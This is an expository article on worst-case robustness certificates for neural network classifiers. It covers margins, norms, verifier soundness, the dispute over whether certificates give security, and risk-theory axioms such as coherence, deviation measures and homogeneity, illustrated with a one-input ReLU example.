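# Axiomatic properties of worst-case robustness certificates for neural networks

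## What a worst-case robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a proven bound on how much the network's output can change when someone alters its input within stated limits, or on how far the input can move before the network's decision changes. The bound holds for the worst alteration, not just a typical one. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from ordinary ones so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives them a different answer. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so testing with it can miss adversarial examples.

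Many defences are still empirical. Defenders train networks to withstand the attacks they know, attackers find better ones, and the cycle repeats. A certificate covers every alteration within its limits, including those that no existing attack would find. It is also a number that people use to compare networks, so one can ask how it should behave, for instance whether it should stay the same when someone doubles all the network's scores. The answer depends on which quantity the number bounds, and several quantities are called robustness.

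### Networks, scores and margins

The standard case is a feed-forward ReLU network that sorts inputs into classes. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies ReLU to every entry; the last layer omits the ReLU. With two layers the whole network is

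f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The vector f(x) contains one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class, so a network with ten classes has nine margins at each input. The decision holds only while every margin is positive, so a tie, where a margin is zero, counts as a lost decision.

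### Norms

Limiting an alteration requires a measure of its size, usually one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For the list (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4. With two inputs, the points within a fixed distance of a centre form a diamond under ℓ1, a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞.

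Each of these norms induces a norm on matrices, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list when the same norm measures the list before and after. For ℓ1 this is the largest sum of absolute values down a column, and for ℓ∞ it is the largest such sum along a row. For ℓ2 it is the largest singular value, or spectral norm. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has induced norms of 7 under ℓ1, √45 ≈ 6.7 under ℓ2 and 9 under ℓ∞, so how sensitive a layer with these weights looks depends on the norm.

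### The perturbation set and the exact robust radius

For a given input, norm and radius ε, the perturbation set consists of every change to the input whose norm is at most ε. The worst-case change is the largest change in the output that any member of this set produces. The exact robust radius is the distance from the input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently; Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion. The exact robust radius depends only on the network, the input and the norm, while the worst-case change also depends on ε.

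A network with a single input number and two classes, A and B, makes these quantities easy to compute. Its hidden layer calculates ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which add up to |x|. Class A has a constant score of 1 and class B has the score |x|, so the margin of A over B is

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

At x = 0 the margin is 1 and the network predicts A. Moving the input by ε in either direction lowers the margin by ε, so the worst-case change is ε and the smallest margin in the perturbation set is 1 − ε. The margin reaches zero at x = 1 and x = −1, so the exact robust radius is 1. The Lipschitz constant of the margin, which is the largest ratio of margin change to input change over all pairs of inputs, is also 1. Because the input is one-dimensional, the three norms coincide and these values are the same under each.

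### Bounds from above and from below

For a large network, nobody can read off the exact radius like this. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, treats the task as minimising each margin over the perturbation set. The decision holds if all of these minima are positive. Solving this exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. The survey also reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius that is even a fixed fraction of the exact one.

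In practice people close in on the exact radius from two sides. An attack searches for an input that the network classifies differently, and any such input bounds the exact robust radius from above, since the nearest one can be no farther away. A certificate bounds it from below. Hence

certified radius ≤ exact robust radius ≤ distance to any adversarial example found.

For the worst-case change, the bounds are reversed. An attack gives a lower bound by finding a change that occurs, and a certificate gives an upper bound that no change can exceed.

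A method is sound if it never claims more robustness than the network has. It is complete if it also settles every case, so that a counterexample exists whenever it fails to prove the decision stable. An incomplete method may answer "unknown" about a network that is in fact robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete verifier can in principle recover the exact radius by bisection. For the one-input network, a query at ε = 2 would return a counterexample, a query at ε = 1 would return the tie at x = 1, and queries at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 would return proofs. Each answer after the first halves the interval that contains the true radius. This is difficult because every query is an instance of the NP-complete problem.

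Suppose three tools examine the one-input network at x = 0. The first is an attack that searches outward in steps of 0.3. It finds its first failure at x = 1.2, where the margin is −0.2, and reports 1.2, a correct upper bound on the radius. If it had stopped at 0.9 without finding a failure, that would have shown nothing about the radius. The second is a sound, Lipschitz-based certifier. If it can prove only that the margin changes at most twice as fast as the input, it divides the margin by 2 and reports 0.5, which is correct but only half the true radius. With the better constant of 1, it would certify every change smaller than 1, the most that any sound method could. The third tool is unsound and might report 1.5, which the attack's failure at x = 1.2 disproves.

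Respectable methods can produce unsound numbers. Weng and colleagues proposed a score, CLEVER, that estimates the Lipschitz constant near an input by sampling slopes, then divides the margin by that estimate. They presented the result as an estimate of a lower bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, replied that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. In the running example, it corresponds to adding a staircase function that rounds x up to the next multiple of 1/255 before it enters the network. The margin is then flat except at the jumps, so randomly sampled slopes are all zero and the network appears insensitive to changes in x. The estimated radius is as large as the sampling region, whatever its size, yet the decision still changes just beyond x = 254/255, or about 0.996. CLEVER is not meant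 for functions like the staircase, which have no finite Lipschitz constant, but Goodfellow notes that replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the constant finite and the failure almost as likely.

Verifiers based on a valid proof can also make false claims, because the software that implements the proof can have bugs or rounding errors. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested four established verifiers on 26 small networks, trained to contain a total of 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks do not find. Any claim of robustness on an instance with a planted counterexample is false. On one convolutional network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT declared all nine such instances robust in one of their configurations. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a shared library whose code assumed, without checking, that average-pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps.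 Its developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of another verifier, Marabou, made false claims on 19 of 20 instances for a small vision transformer, and the cause remains unknown. On most of the other networks, no verifier made a false claim.

The annual competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the main track the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties, found 1,182 counterexamples and had one result marked incorrect. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955 results marked incorrect and finished with no points. The incorrect results include alleged violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false certificates. The counts could also miss some false certificates, because the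 organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance and a false proof is penalised only if another tool produces a counterexample.

### What lies outside the claim

Brau and colleagues stress that a sound certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. If the right label for x = 0 in the running example were B, the certified radius of 0.5 would be just as valid, and would guarantee the wrong answer from −0.5 to 0.5. On test data, researchers account for this by reporting certified robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen radius. Computing it requires true labels, which a system in use does not have.

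A certificate also does not show that the input is clean. Suppose someone submits x = 1.4, which the network puts in class B, and an attacker shifts it by 1.2 to x = 0.2. The network now predicts A with a margin of 0.8, so a perfect certifier would give the attacker's input a radius of 0.8. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this problem on real image classifiers, where large-norm perturbations produced adversarial images with "spoofed" certificates.

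A certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside its perturbation set. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters most of its pixels and can move it well outside a small ball, though no person would relabel the picture. The guarantee can also be much smaller in a different norm. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 on a colour image of 3,072 numbers guarantees, on its own, an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/√3072, about 0.018. Finally, the norm may be a poor proxy for what people care about. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), which concerns models that decode signals from the nervous system, points out that a perturbation of small norm can still have consequences for the user.

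### Whether certificates provide security

These gaps underlie a dispute about what certificates are for. Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (ICML 2025) that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Papers usually call that input an adversarial example, which presumes that the starting input is genuine and its label correct. If the starting input is itself adversarial, the nearest differently classified input may be the genuine one. Cullen and colleagues say that the only reliable, actionable information a certification technique currently gives is the absence of a certificate. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. In the running example, an attacker who sees a published radius of 0.5 can start searching at that distance. They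 recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, but this helps only when the network's weights are secret, because an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificate.

Two years earlier, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) made the opposing case in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They grant that the norm-bounded attacker is artificial, too weak because real attackers respect no such limit and too strong because few of them control every pixel. But they defend certifying robustness against this attacker as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A formal proof needs a formal perturbation set, and nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". Using a second network to judge similarity doesn't solve this, because the attacker can target that network too. The methods also extend beyond pixel changes to transformations such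 as rotation, where one can bound the angle instead.

Mangal and colleagues then prove two guarantees, one of which concerns accuracy. If inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and no change of size ε alters a true label, then the certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against every attacker limited to ε, known or unknown. For example, if the network is correct and certified on 60% of inputs, no such attacker can push its accuracy below 60%, apart from statistical error from measuring that percentage on a finite test set.

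The other guarantee concerns a deployed system that answers only when it can certify radius ε and otherwise abstains. If the system answers and an attacker has moved the input by at most ε, the original input lies within the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer.

This is compatible with the claim that certificates cannot be used to distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones, as the running example shows. If the system requires a certified radius of 0.5 and receives x = 0.2, an attacker limited to 0.5 must have started between −0.3 and 0.7. The network predicts A throughout that range, so the attack did not change the prediction. The attacker who started at 1.4 moved the input by 1.2, which exceeds the limit. The system could require a radius of 1.2 instead, but it would then abstain on all of class A, because no input in that class has an exact robust radius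 above 1. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker stays within the certified norm and radius.

Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone deploying a network knows a bound on the attacker, and whether they will remember that the guarantee depends on it. Cullen and colleagues expect that the answer to both is no. To the objection that partial protection is better than none, they reply that the word "guarantee" encourages complacency and could turn certification into "security theater" that displaces other safeguards. They support this largely by analogy with differential privacy, a method for releasing statistics without exposing individuals, where the worry is that privacy guarantees become advertising. They call for studies of how the framing of certificates affects users' expectations. Until someone does those studies,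 the prediction about complacency is plausible but has little direct evidence, while the need to state the norm and the radius with every certificate follows from the definitions alone.

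## The properties proposed for a worst-case measure

No agreed list of axioms exists for measures of a neural network's robustness, so anyone who wants one has to assemble it from risk theory, the theory of norms and a few recent machine-learning papers. Researchers in risk theory, the branch of mathematical finance that condenses an uncertain loss into one number, have long used axioms, but they have no single list either. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure that has all of them coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* also starts from four axioms, but shares only monotonicity with the older list. Only expected shortfall, a measure that averages the worst losses and is now used by banking regulators, satisfies all four of the newer axioms.

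Lists of properties differ because researchers want different things from a measure. Each property therefore needs a reason, and researchers usually give one by showing what goes wrong without it.

### What each property applies to

Words such as "monotone" and "homogeneous" are incomplete until one specifies what varies, which can be the loss (a number that is larger when the network's answer is worse), the network function, the perturbation set or the weights.

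Suppose a one-input network has margin m(x) = 1 − |x| and is evaluated at x = 0. Doubling all its scores raises the worst-case change from ε to 2ε but leaves the exact robust radius at 1. The worst-case change is positively homogeneous of degree 1 in the function, and the robust radius is positively homogeneous of degree 0. This does not make the worst-case change homogeneous in the perturbation size ε. Doubling ε also doubles the worst-case change of this margin, but the worst-case change of ReLU(x − 1) at x = 0 is 0 when ε = 1 and 1 when ε = 2.

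Representation invariance requires two sets of weights that compute the same function to get the same value. The sum of the two layers' spectral norms lacks this property. If the first layer's weights are multiplied by 10 and the last layer's are divided by 10, the network computes the same function as before, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But the sum rises from about 2.8 to 14.3. When a measure lacks representation invariance, a developer can improve a network's score without changing any of its predictions. A bound computed from the weights can lack the property and still be sound, but its value then depends partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights is used.

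Monotonicity has two versions. The first requires that increasing the losses never lowers the measure, and the second requires that enlarging the perturbation set never lowers it. Averages violate the second. If the loss is |x| and the tester tries x = −1, 0 and 1, the average loss is 2/3. Adding x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 lowers it to 0.6, so the network seems more robust because the tester included milder perturbations. The maximum loss is 1 in both cases.

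### Axioms for a loss

Risk theorists describe an uncertain loss as a function X on a set of scenarios. For a network, the scenarios can be the members of the perturbation set, and X gives the loss that each of them causes. A coherent measure R assigns a number to every X and satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every scenario, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- Translation equivariance: R(X + c) = R(X) + c for every constant c.
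- Positive homogeneity: R(tX) = tR(X) for every t > 0.
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).

Finance papers often let X stand for a gain, which reverses some signs. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, write the translation axiom as ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m, because their ρ is the capital a regulator requires, and adding m in cash reduces that requirement by m. Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong (2018), in *Risk-Averse Classification*, apply the axioms to classification errors and use the same signs as the list above.

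Suppose three equally likely perturbations of a photograph cause losses of 1, 2 and 6 in one network. The mean loss is 3 and the maximum is 6; both measures are coherent. A second network has losses of 4, 0 and 1 on the same perturbations, so its maximum is 4. The summed losses are 5, 2 and 7. Their maximum, 7, is less than the sum of the separate maxima, 6 + 4 = 10, because the two networks do worst on different perturbations.

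Engineers often guard against uncertainty by adding a few standard deviations to the mean, but this rule can violate monotonicity. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, finds the rule appealing but points out that it is not coherent. Suppose one network loses 1 on each of two equally likely inputs, while a second network loses 1 on one input and 0 on the other. With two standard deviations added, the rule gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the first network and 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the second. It rates the second network as riskier, even though its loss is no higher on either input.

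Translation equivariance keeps the measure on the same scale as the loss. Suppose the loss is the negative of the margin, and a change to the network's biases lowers the margin by 0.5 at every input. The worst-case loss should then rise by exactly 0.5. Otherwise, we couldn't tell from its value whether the smallest margin is still positive.

If a measure is subadditive, the measure of a sum is at most the sum of the measures, so bounds on the parts add up to a bound on the whole. This is useful because many networks contain residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input, and others average the scores of several networks. The axiom has critics. Föllmer and Weber report that Kou and Peng proposed in 2014 to return to value at risk, a quantile of the loss that is not subadditive, because it reacts less to the extreme tail of the distribution. This objection matters little for a worst-case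 certificate, which is meant to react to the extreme.

Vitt and colleagues list convexity where Artzner and colleagues list subadditivity. Convexity means that R(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1. If R(0) = 0, any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply the third, so the two lists describe the same measures. The choice between convexity and subadditivity matters only when someone drops positive homogeneity, as Föllmer and Weber do.

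### Axioms for a change

Many certificates bound the worst-case change in the output, which requires a different translation axiom from the worst-case loss. Adding a constant to the margin everywhere shifts the worst-case loss but does not affect the worst-case change. No measure can satisfy both R(X + c) = R(X) + c and R(X + c) = R(X) when c is not zero, so a list of properties for "robustness" can be inconsistent if it does not specify which quantity it covers.

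Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2006), in *Generalized deviations in risk analysis*, took their axioms from the standard deviation. A deviation measure D satisfies:

- D(X + c) = D(X) for every constant c.
- D(0) = 0, and D(tX) = tD(X) for every t > 0.
- D(X + Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y).
- D(X) ≥ 0, with D(X) > 0 whenever X is not constant.

The properties do not include monotonicity in the loss, because a measure of spread cannot satisfy it. Losses of 1 and 0 are never larger than losses of 1 and 1, but they have more spread. The same pair revealed the flaw in the safety rule, where the lack of monotonicity was a defect because the rule was a measure of loss.

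Subtracting the mean from a coherent measure gives a deviation measure, provided the coherent measure exceeds the mean for every non-constant loss. For example, with losses of 1, 2 and 6, the maximum minus the mean is 6 − 3 = 3.

A deviation measure resembles a norm on losses with mean zero, but Rockafellar and colleagues allow it to treat X and −X differently. In the same example, the mean minus the minimum is 2, not 3. This asymmetry is useful for certificates because only a falling margin can change the decision. In the one-input network at x = 0, the margin can fall by ε but cannot rise.

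Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, connected these axioms with an adversary. They start from a nominal distribution P over the scenarios and let the adversary replace it with any distribution Q from a set 𝒬(ε). This set grows with ε and contains only P when ε = 0. The worst-case expected cost is

V(ε) = max E_Q[X] over all Q in 𝒬(ε),

where E_Q[X] is the average of X under Q. Worst-case sensitivity is the rate at which this cost begins to rise, which is the right derivative of V at zero:

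V′(0⁺) = lim (V(ε) − E_P[X]) / ε as ε shrinks to 0.

Gotoh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, worst-case sensitivity is a deviation measure. Their definition of a deviation measure does not require subadditivity, but worst-case sensitivity is subadditive anyway. For a fixed ε, the largest expectation of X + Y is at most the largest expectation of X plus the largest expectation of Y. Subtracting the nominal means, dividing by ε and taking the limit all preserve this inequality.

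The value depends on what the adversary may do. For losses of 1, 2 and 6 with equal nominal probabilities, their formulas give:

| What the adversary may do | Worst-case sensitivity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mix P with the worst scenario, giving the latter weight ε | maximum − mean | 3 |
| Change the probabilities by at most ε in total | (maximum − minimum) / 2 | 2.5 |
| Multiply each probability by at most 1 + ε | mean − minimum | 2 |
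| Choose any Q whose relative entropy from P is at most ε | √(2 × variance), per unit of √ε | about 3.06 |

Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. When it is limited to ε, the worst-case expected loss at first rises in proportion to √ε. The ordinary derivative at zero is therefore infinite, so Gotoh and colleagues divide by √ε instead of ε. They also consider an adversary whose changes are measured by the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it travels. The sensitivity is then the steepest slope of the loss from any data point to any other point, which is close to a Lipschitz constant.

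A measure can have the right properties and still not be useful. For the adversary with sensitivity "mean − minimum", the sensitivity depends on how far the lowest loss falls below the mean. A decision-maker who guards against this adversary may lengthen the tail of high losses, and Gotoh and colleagues warn that the resulting decision can be less robust, judged by another uncertainty set, than one that ignores uncertainty. In their inventory problem, the distance-based sensitivity is the same for every decision, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

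Their theorem also doesn't directly cover a certificate at a single input, because it assumes that every scenario has positive probability. A certificate starts from one unperturbed input, so all the nominal probability is on "no change". If that input is already the worst one, the largest rise in the loss is zero even when the loss is not constant. Strict positivity then fails, but the other deviation axioms still hold.

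### Norms and composition

The theory of norms adds a rule about functions applied one after another, which risk theory has little use for. A seminorm p on functions satisfies p(f) ≥ 0, p(tf) = |t| p(f) for every number t, and p(f + g) ≤ p(f) + p(g). Unlike a norm, a seminorm may be zero for a nonzero function. A measure of change needs this exception because a constant function may have large outputs but never changes. The absolute value around t makes p(−f) equal to p(f), so a seminorm, unlike a deviation measure, cannot distinguish falls from rises.

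Submultiplicativity requires that p(g ∘ f) ≤ p(g) p(f), where g ∘ f means applying f and then g. The Lipschitz constant satisfies this if the output of f and the input of g use the same norm. If f stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and g by at most a factor of 2, then g ∘ f stretches them by at most a factor of 6. A deep network is a composition of layers, so a rule of this kind is needed to bound the network by multiplying bounds on its layers.

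The submultiplicative inequality can be far from tight. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(−x), each with Lipschitz constant 1. The output of f is never negative, so g always turns it into 0. The composition g(f(x)) therefore has Lipschitz constant 0, while the product of the two constants is 1. The inequality is still true of Lipschitz constants, so an objection to submultiplicativity is an objection to relying on it for precision.

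### A coherent measure as a set of distributions

Under a continuity condition, every coherent measure has the form

R(X) = sup E_Q[X] over all Q in 𝒬,

where 𝒬 is a fixed set of distributions over the scenarios and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit of ever larger ones. Mathematicians call this the dual representation. The easy direction is that any such supremum satisfies the four axioms. The converse is more surprising, because the axioms mention no adversary, yet anyone who accepts all four has in effect chosen a set of distributions and let an adversary pick the worst.

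Three scenarios with losses 1, 2 and 6 show how R depends on 𝒬. If 𝒬 contains only the nominal distribution, R is the mean, 3. If no scenario may have a probability above 1/2, the adversary puts 1/2 on each of the losses 2 and 6, which gives 4. If every distribution is allowed, the adversary puts all the probability on the scenario with loss 6, which gives 6. The hard worst case behind a certificate likewise allows every distribution on the perturbation set. An adversary who randomises does no better than one who always uses the single worst perturbation, since an average cannot exceed its largest term.

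Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use a smaller set in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. Their adversary picks the part of the population on which a model does worst, but that part must make up at least a fraction α of the whole. With α = 2/3, the losses above give 4. For a model that predicts doses of a blood thinner, they suggest α = 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older. They also look for the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, which they call a certificate of robustness. They estimate this α from a sample, so it is not proven in the way that a verifier's result for a perturbation set is.

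The representation can also save computation. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train controllers for uncertain environments. They apply a coherent measure to a distribution of possible environments and prove that this is equivalent to protecting against a worst-case distribution from a suitable set. Their method therefore doesn't need to search for the worst distribution during training.

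Rockafellar finds the hard worst case strongly attractive because it avoids having to specify probabilities. He objects that it considers only the worst outcome, however unlikely, and that sometimes no available design can withstand every outcome. These objections concern the size of 𝒬 rather than the axioms, which the mean and the maximum both satisfy.

When the scenarios form a continuum, risk theorists usually take the supremum while ignoring sets of probability zero, but a certificate must account for those sets. In the one-input network at x = 0 with ε = 1, let the loss be 1 if the decision fails and 0 if it holds. The decision fails only at the two ties, x = −1 and x = 1. These points have probability zero under a uniform distribution, so the risk theorist's supremum is 0, while the true worst case is 1.

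Positive homogeneity is the axiom that risk theorists themselves dispute most directly. Föllmer and Weber call its consequence "questionable from a financial point of view", since a position that is acceptable at one size would remain acceptable at any multiple. They work mainly with convex risk measures, which keep monotonicity, translation equivariance and convexity but drop homogeneity. The dual representation becomes

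R(X) = sup (E_Q[X] − α(Q)),

where the penalty α(Q) is larger for distributions that one takes less seriously. A coherent measure is the special case in which every penalty is either zero or infinite. A perturbation set works in the same way, since a perturbation inside it costs the adversary nothing and one outside it is forbidden.

A measure could instead let the adversary move the input by any amount δ and subtract a penalty of δ² from the loss. In the one-input network at x = 0, let the loss be the score of class B, which is |x|. The adversary maximises |δ| − δ² by moving 1/2, which gives a measure of 1/4. If all the network's scores are doubled, the adversary maximises 2|δ| − δ² by moving 1, which gives a measure of 1, so doubling the loss quadruples the measure.

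Whether this lack of homogeneity is a defect depends on whether the scale of the scores has meaning. Vitt and colleagues note that multiplying a linear classifier's weights by a positive constant leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged, and conclude that it only makes sense to compare normalised classifiers. Dividing a homogeneous measure by the margin removes the arbitrary scale. For the soft adversary, doubling the scores raises that ratio from 1/4 to 1/2 without changing any decision. The case for homogeneity is therefore stronger for classification scores than for bank portfolios. It is weaker for outputs with a fixed unit, such as a drug dose in milligrams, because they cannot be rescaled freely.

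### Five properties for embeddings

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, drew up a list for machine learning directly. They study models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use to classify the image or estimate depth. An embedding has no margin, so they measure how much it varies under ordinary edits such as JPEG compression or a change of brightness. Let K be the set of allowed settings of an edit, including one that leaves the image alone. They want a score R(K), where a larger value means less robustness, with these properties:

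- Bounded domain: R(K) lies between 0 and 1.
- Monotonicity: if K₁ is a subset of K₂, then R(K₁) ≤ R(K₂).
- Best robustness: R(K) = 0 if every edited image has the same embedding as the original.
- Worst robustness: R(K) = 1 if the embeddings for some subset of the settings sum to zero.
- Rotational invariance: rotating all embeddings together leaves R(K) unchanged.

The three metrics compared all apply to sets of embeddings of Euclidean length 1. The cosine metric is (1 − s)/2, where s is the smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings in the set. The Euclidean metric is half the largest distance between any two embeddings. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

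Suppose three edits produce unit vectors 120° apart in a plane:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

The cosine between any two of the unit vectors is −1/2, so the cosine metric is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. The distance between any two is √3, so the Euclidean metric is √3/2 ≈ 0.866. The second value is the square root of the first because the squared distance between unit vectors u and v is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the square of half the distance is (1 − cos(u, v))/2, which is the cosine metric. The two metrics therefore always rank models in the same order.

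The three vectors sum to zero, so the worst-robustness property requires a score of 1, but neither of these metrics gives that score. Rescaling them cannot fix this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an increasing function that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 must map 0.75 to a value below 1.

DivergenceRadius gives exactly 1. The value cannot be larger, because a ball of radius 1 around the origin contains every unit vector. It also cannot be smaller, wherever the ball is centred. The squared distance from a centre c to a unit vector v is 1 + |c|² − 2c·v. Since the vectors sum to zero, the average of this squared distance is 1 + |c|², so at least one vector lies at distance 1 or more from c. The same argument works for any number of unit vectors that sum to zero. The other four properties follow quickly from the definition of the ball; for example, a ball that contains the larger set of embeddings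 also contains the smaller one.

DivergenceRadius is the only one of the three metrics with all five properties, but this is partly because of which properties were chosen. Two embeddings that point in opposite directions sum to zero and have a DivergenceRadius of 1, as do three embeddings 120° apart. Someone who cares how far apart two edited versions of an image can drift may want to distinguish these cases, and the cosine metric does so. Liu and colleagues keep the cosine metric in their experiments because, they argue, the worst-robustness case does not occur for the edits they test. Their findings are consistent across the metrics.

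A property that suits one kind of output may be wrong for another. Rotational invariance suits embeddings, because a program that uses them can usually undo a rotation. But rotating the class scores (3, 1) by 90° gives (−1, 3), which changes the predicted class from the first to the second. A measure of how robust a classifier's decision is has no reason to ignore that change.

Some edits have a continuous range of settings, so it is impossible to compute an embedding for every one. Liu and colleagues instead calculate the metric on a sample of settings. By monotonicity, the result is never higher than the true value. If a sample included just two of the three vectors above, the smallest ball around them would have radius 0.866 instead of 1. In their tests with JPEG compression, the average DivergenceRadius rose with sample size and levelled off at about five equally spaced settings, or twenty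 random ones. Five equally spaced settings are therefore a sensible choice for measurement, but this result doesn't prove anything about the settings in between. Because the sampled value is only a lower bound, it can't serve as a certificate of sensitivity, which must be an upper bound.

### Bounded scores and homogeneous measures

Liu and colleagues want scores between 0 and 1 so that people can interpret and compare them. In risk theory and the theory of norms, a desired property is positive homogeneity. If functions can be scaled freely, no useful measure can be positively homogeneous and also stay between 0 and 1.

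Suppose a measure μ satisfies μ(tf) = tμ(f) for every t > 0 and never exceeds 1. If some function f had μ(f) = a > 0, then setting t = 2/a would give μ(tf) = (2/a) × a = 2, which contradicts the bound. So μ must be zero for every function. The same argument works for any upper limit, since μ(tf) will exceed it when t is large enough.

Liu and colleagues avoid the conflict because their embeddings have length 1. Doubling such an embedding produces a vector of length 2, which is not an allowed output, so t cannot vary. Dividing each non-zero output by its length imposes the same restriction on other networks. Because tf(x)/|tf(x)| = f(x)/|f(x)| for every positive t, any score computed from the normalised outputs has degree 0 in the original function, which is compatible with boundedness.

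Another option is to compress the scale, for example by reporting μ/(1 + μ) instead of μ. The result is always below 1 and ranks functions in the same order. If μ is a deviation measure, the compressed version keeps every axiom except homogeneity. Measures of 1 and 2 become 0.5 and about 0.67, so a reader can still see which function is more sensitive but can no longer tell from the ratio of the scores that it is twice as sensitive.

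## Which properties the exact worst-case quantities have

A computed bound may violate one of these properties because of the approximation or because the exact quantity violates it too. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the exact quantities first. Most of the proofs take a line or two, and small counterexamples show which properties fail.

### The largest loss over a fixed perturbation set

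Let S be a perturbation set, let X(δ) be the loss that a perturbation δ causes, and let M(X) be the largest value of X on S. This value exists for continuous losses, such as the negative of a ReLU network's margin, because the set of all changes of norm at most ε is closed and bounded. M has all four properties of a coherent measure:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y everywhere, then X(δ) ≤ Y(δ) ≤ M(Y) for every δ. No value of X exceeds M(Y), so M(X) ≤ M(Y).
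- Translation equivariance: adding c to every loss leaves the same perturbation the worst and raises its loss by c, so M(X + c) = M(X) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by t > 0 also leaves the same perturbation the worst, so M(tX) = tM(X).
- Subadditivity: X(δ) + Y(δ) ≤ M(X) + M(Y) for every δ, including the one that maximises the sum. Hence M(X + Y) ≤ M(X) + M(Y).

Subadditivity is strict when no single perturbation maximises both losses. If M(X + Y) were equal to M(X) + M(Y), both losses would have to reach their maxima at any perturbation δ* that maximises their sum, because neither can exceed its own maximum.

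For example, suppose a one-input network has margin 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For inputs within ε = 1 of x = 0, ReLU(x) reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1, and ReLU(−x) reaches its maximum of 1 at x = −1. Their sum is |x|, which has a maximum of 1, while the two separate maxima add up to 2. Bounding the two hidden units separately and adding the bounds therefore proves only that the margin is at least 1 − 2ε. This certifies changes smaller than 0.5, although the exact robust radius is 1.

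By contrast, M(max(X, Y)) always equals max(M(X), M(Y)), because the maximum over losses and the maximum over perturbations can be taken in either order. A verifier can therefore examine the nine margins of a ten-class network one at a time and still get the exact answer. Similarly, the largest loss on the union of S and T is the larger of the largest losses on S and on T, because every member of the union belongs to S or to T. Enlarging the perturbation set therefore never lowers M, and a verifier can split a difficult region into pieces, solve each piece and keep the largest result.

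### Changes in the output

The worst-case change of f at x, which is the largest ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over the perturbation set, is a seminorm on functions. It is never negative, and replacing f by tf multiplies every difference by t and every norm by |t|. For a sum, the triangle inequality gives

‖(f + g)(x + δ) − (f + g)(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ + ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖,

and neither term on the right can exceed the worst-case change of its own function. If one divides each difference by the distance between the two inputs, the same steps show that the Lipschitz constant is a seminorm on the functions for which it is finite.

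The two seminorms are zero for different functions. A Lipschitz constant of 0 means the function is constant everywhere, whereas the worst-case change is 0 whenever the function is constant within ε of x. For example, the worst-case change of ReLU(x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 with ε = 1.

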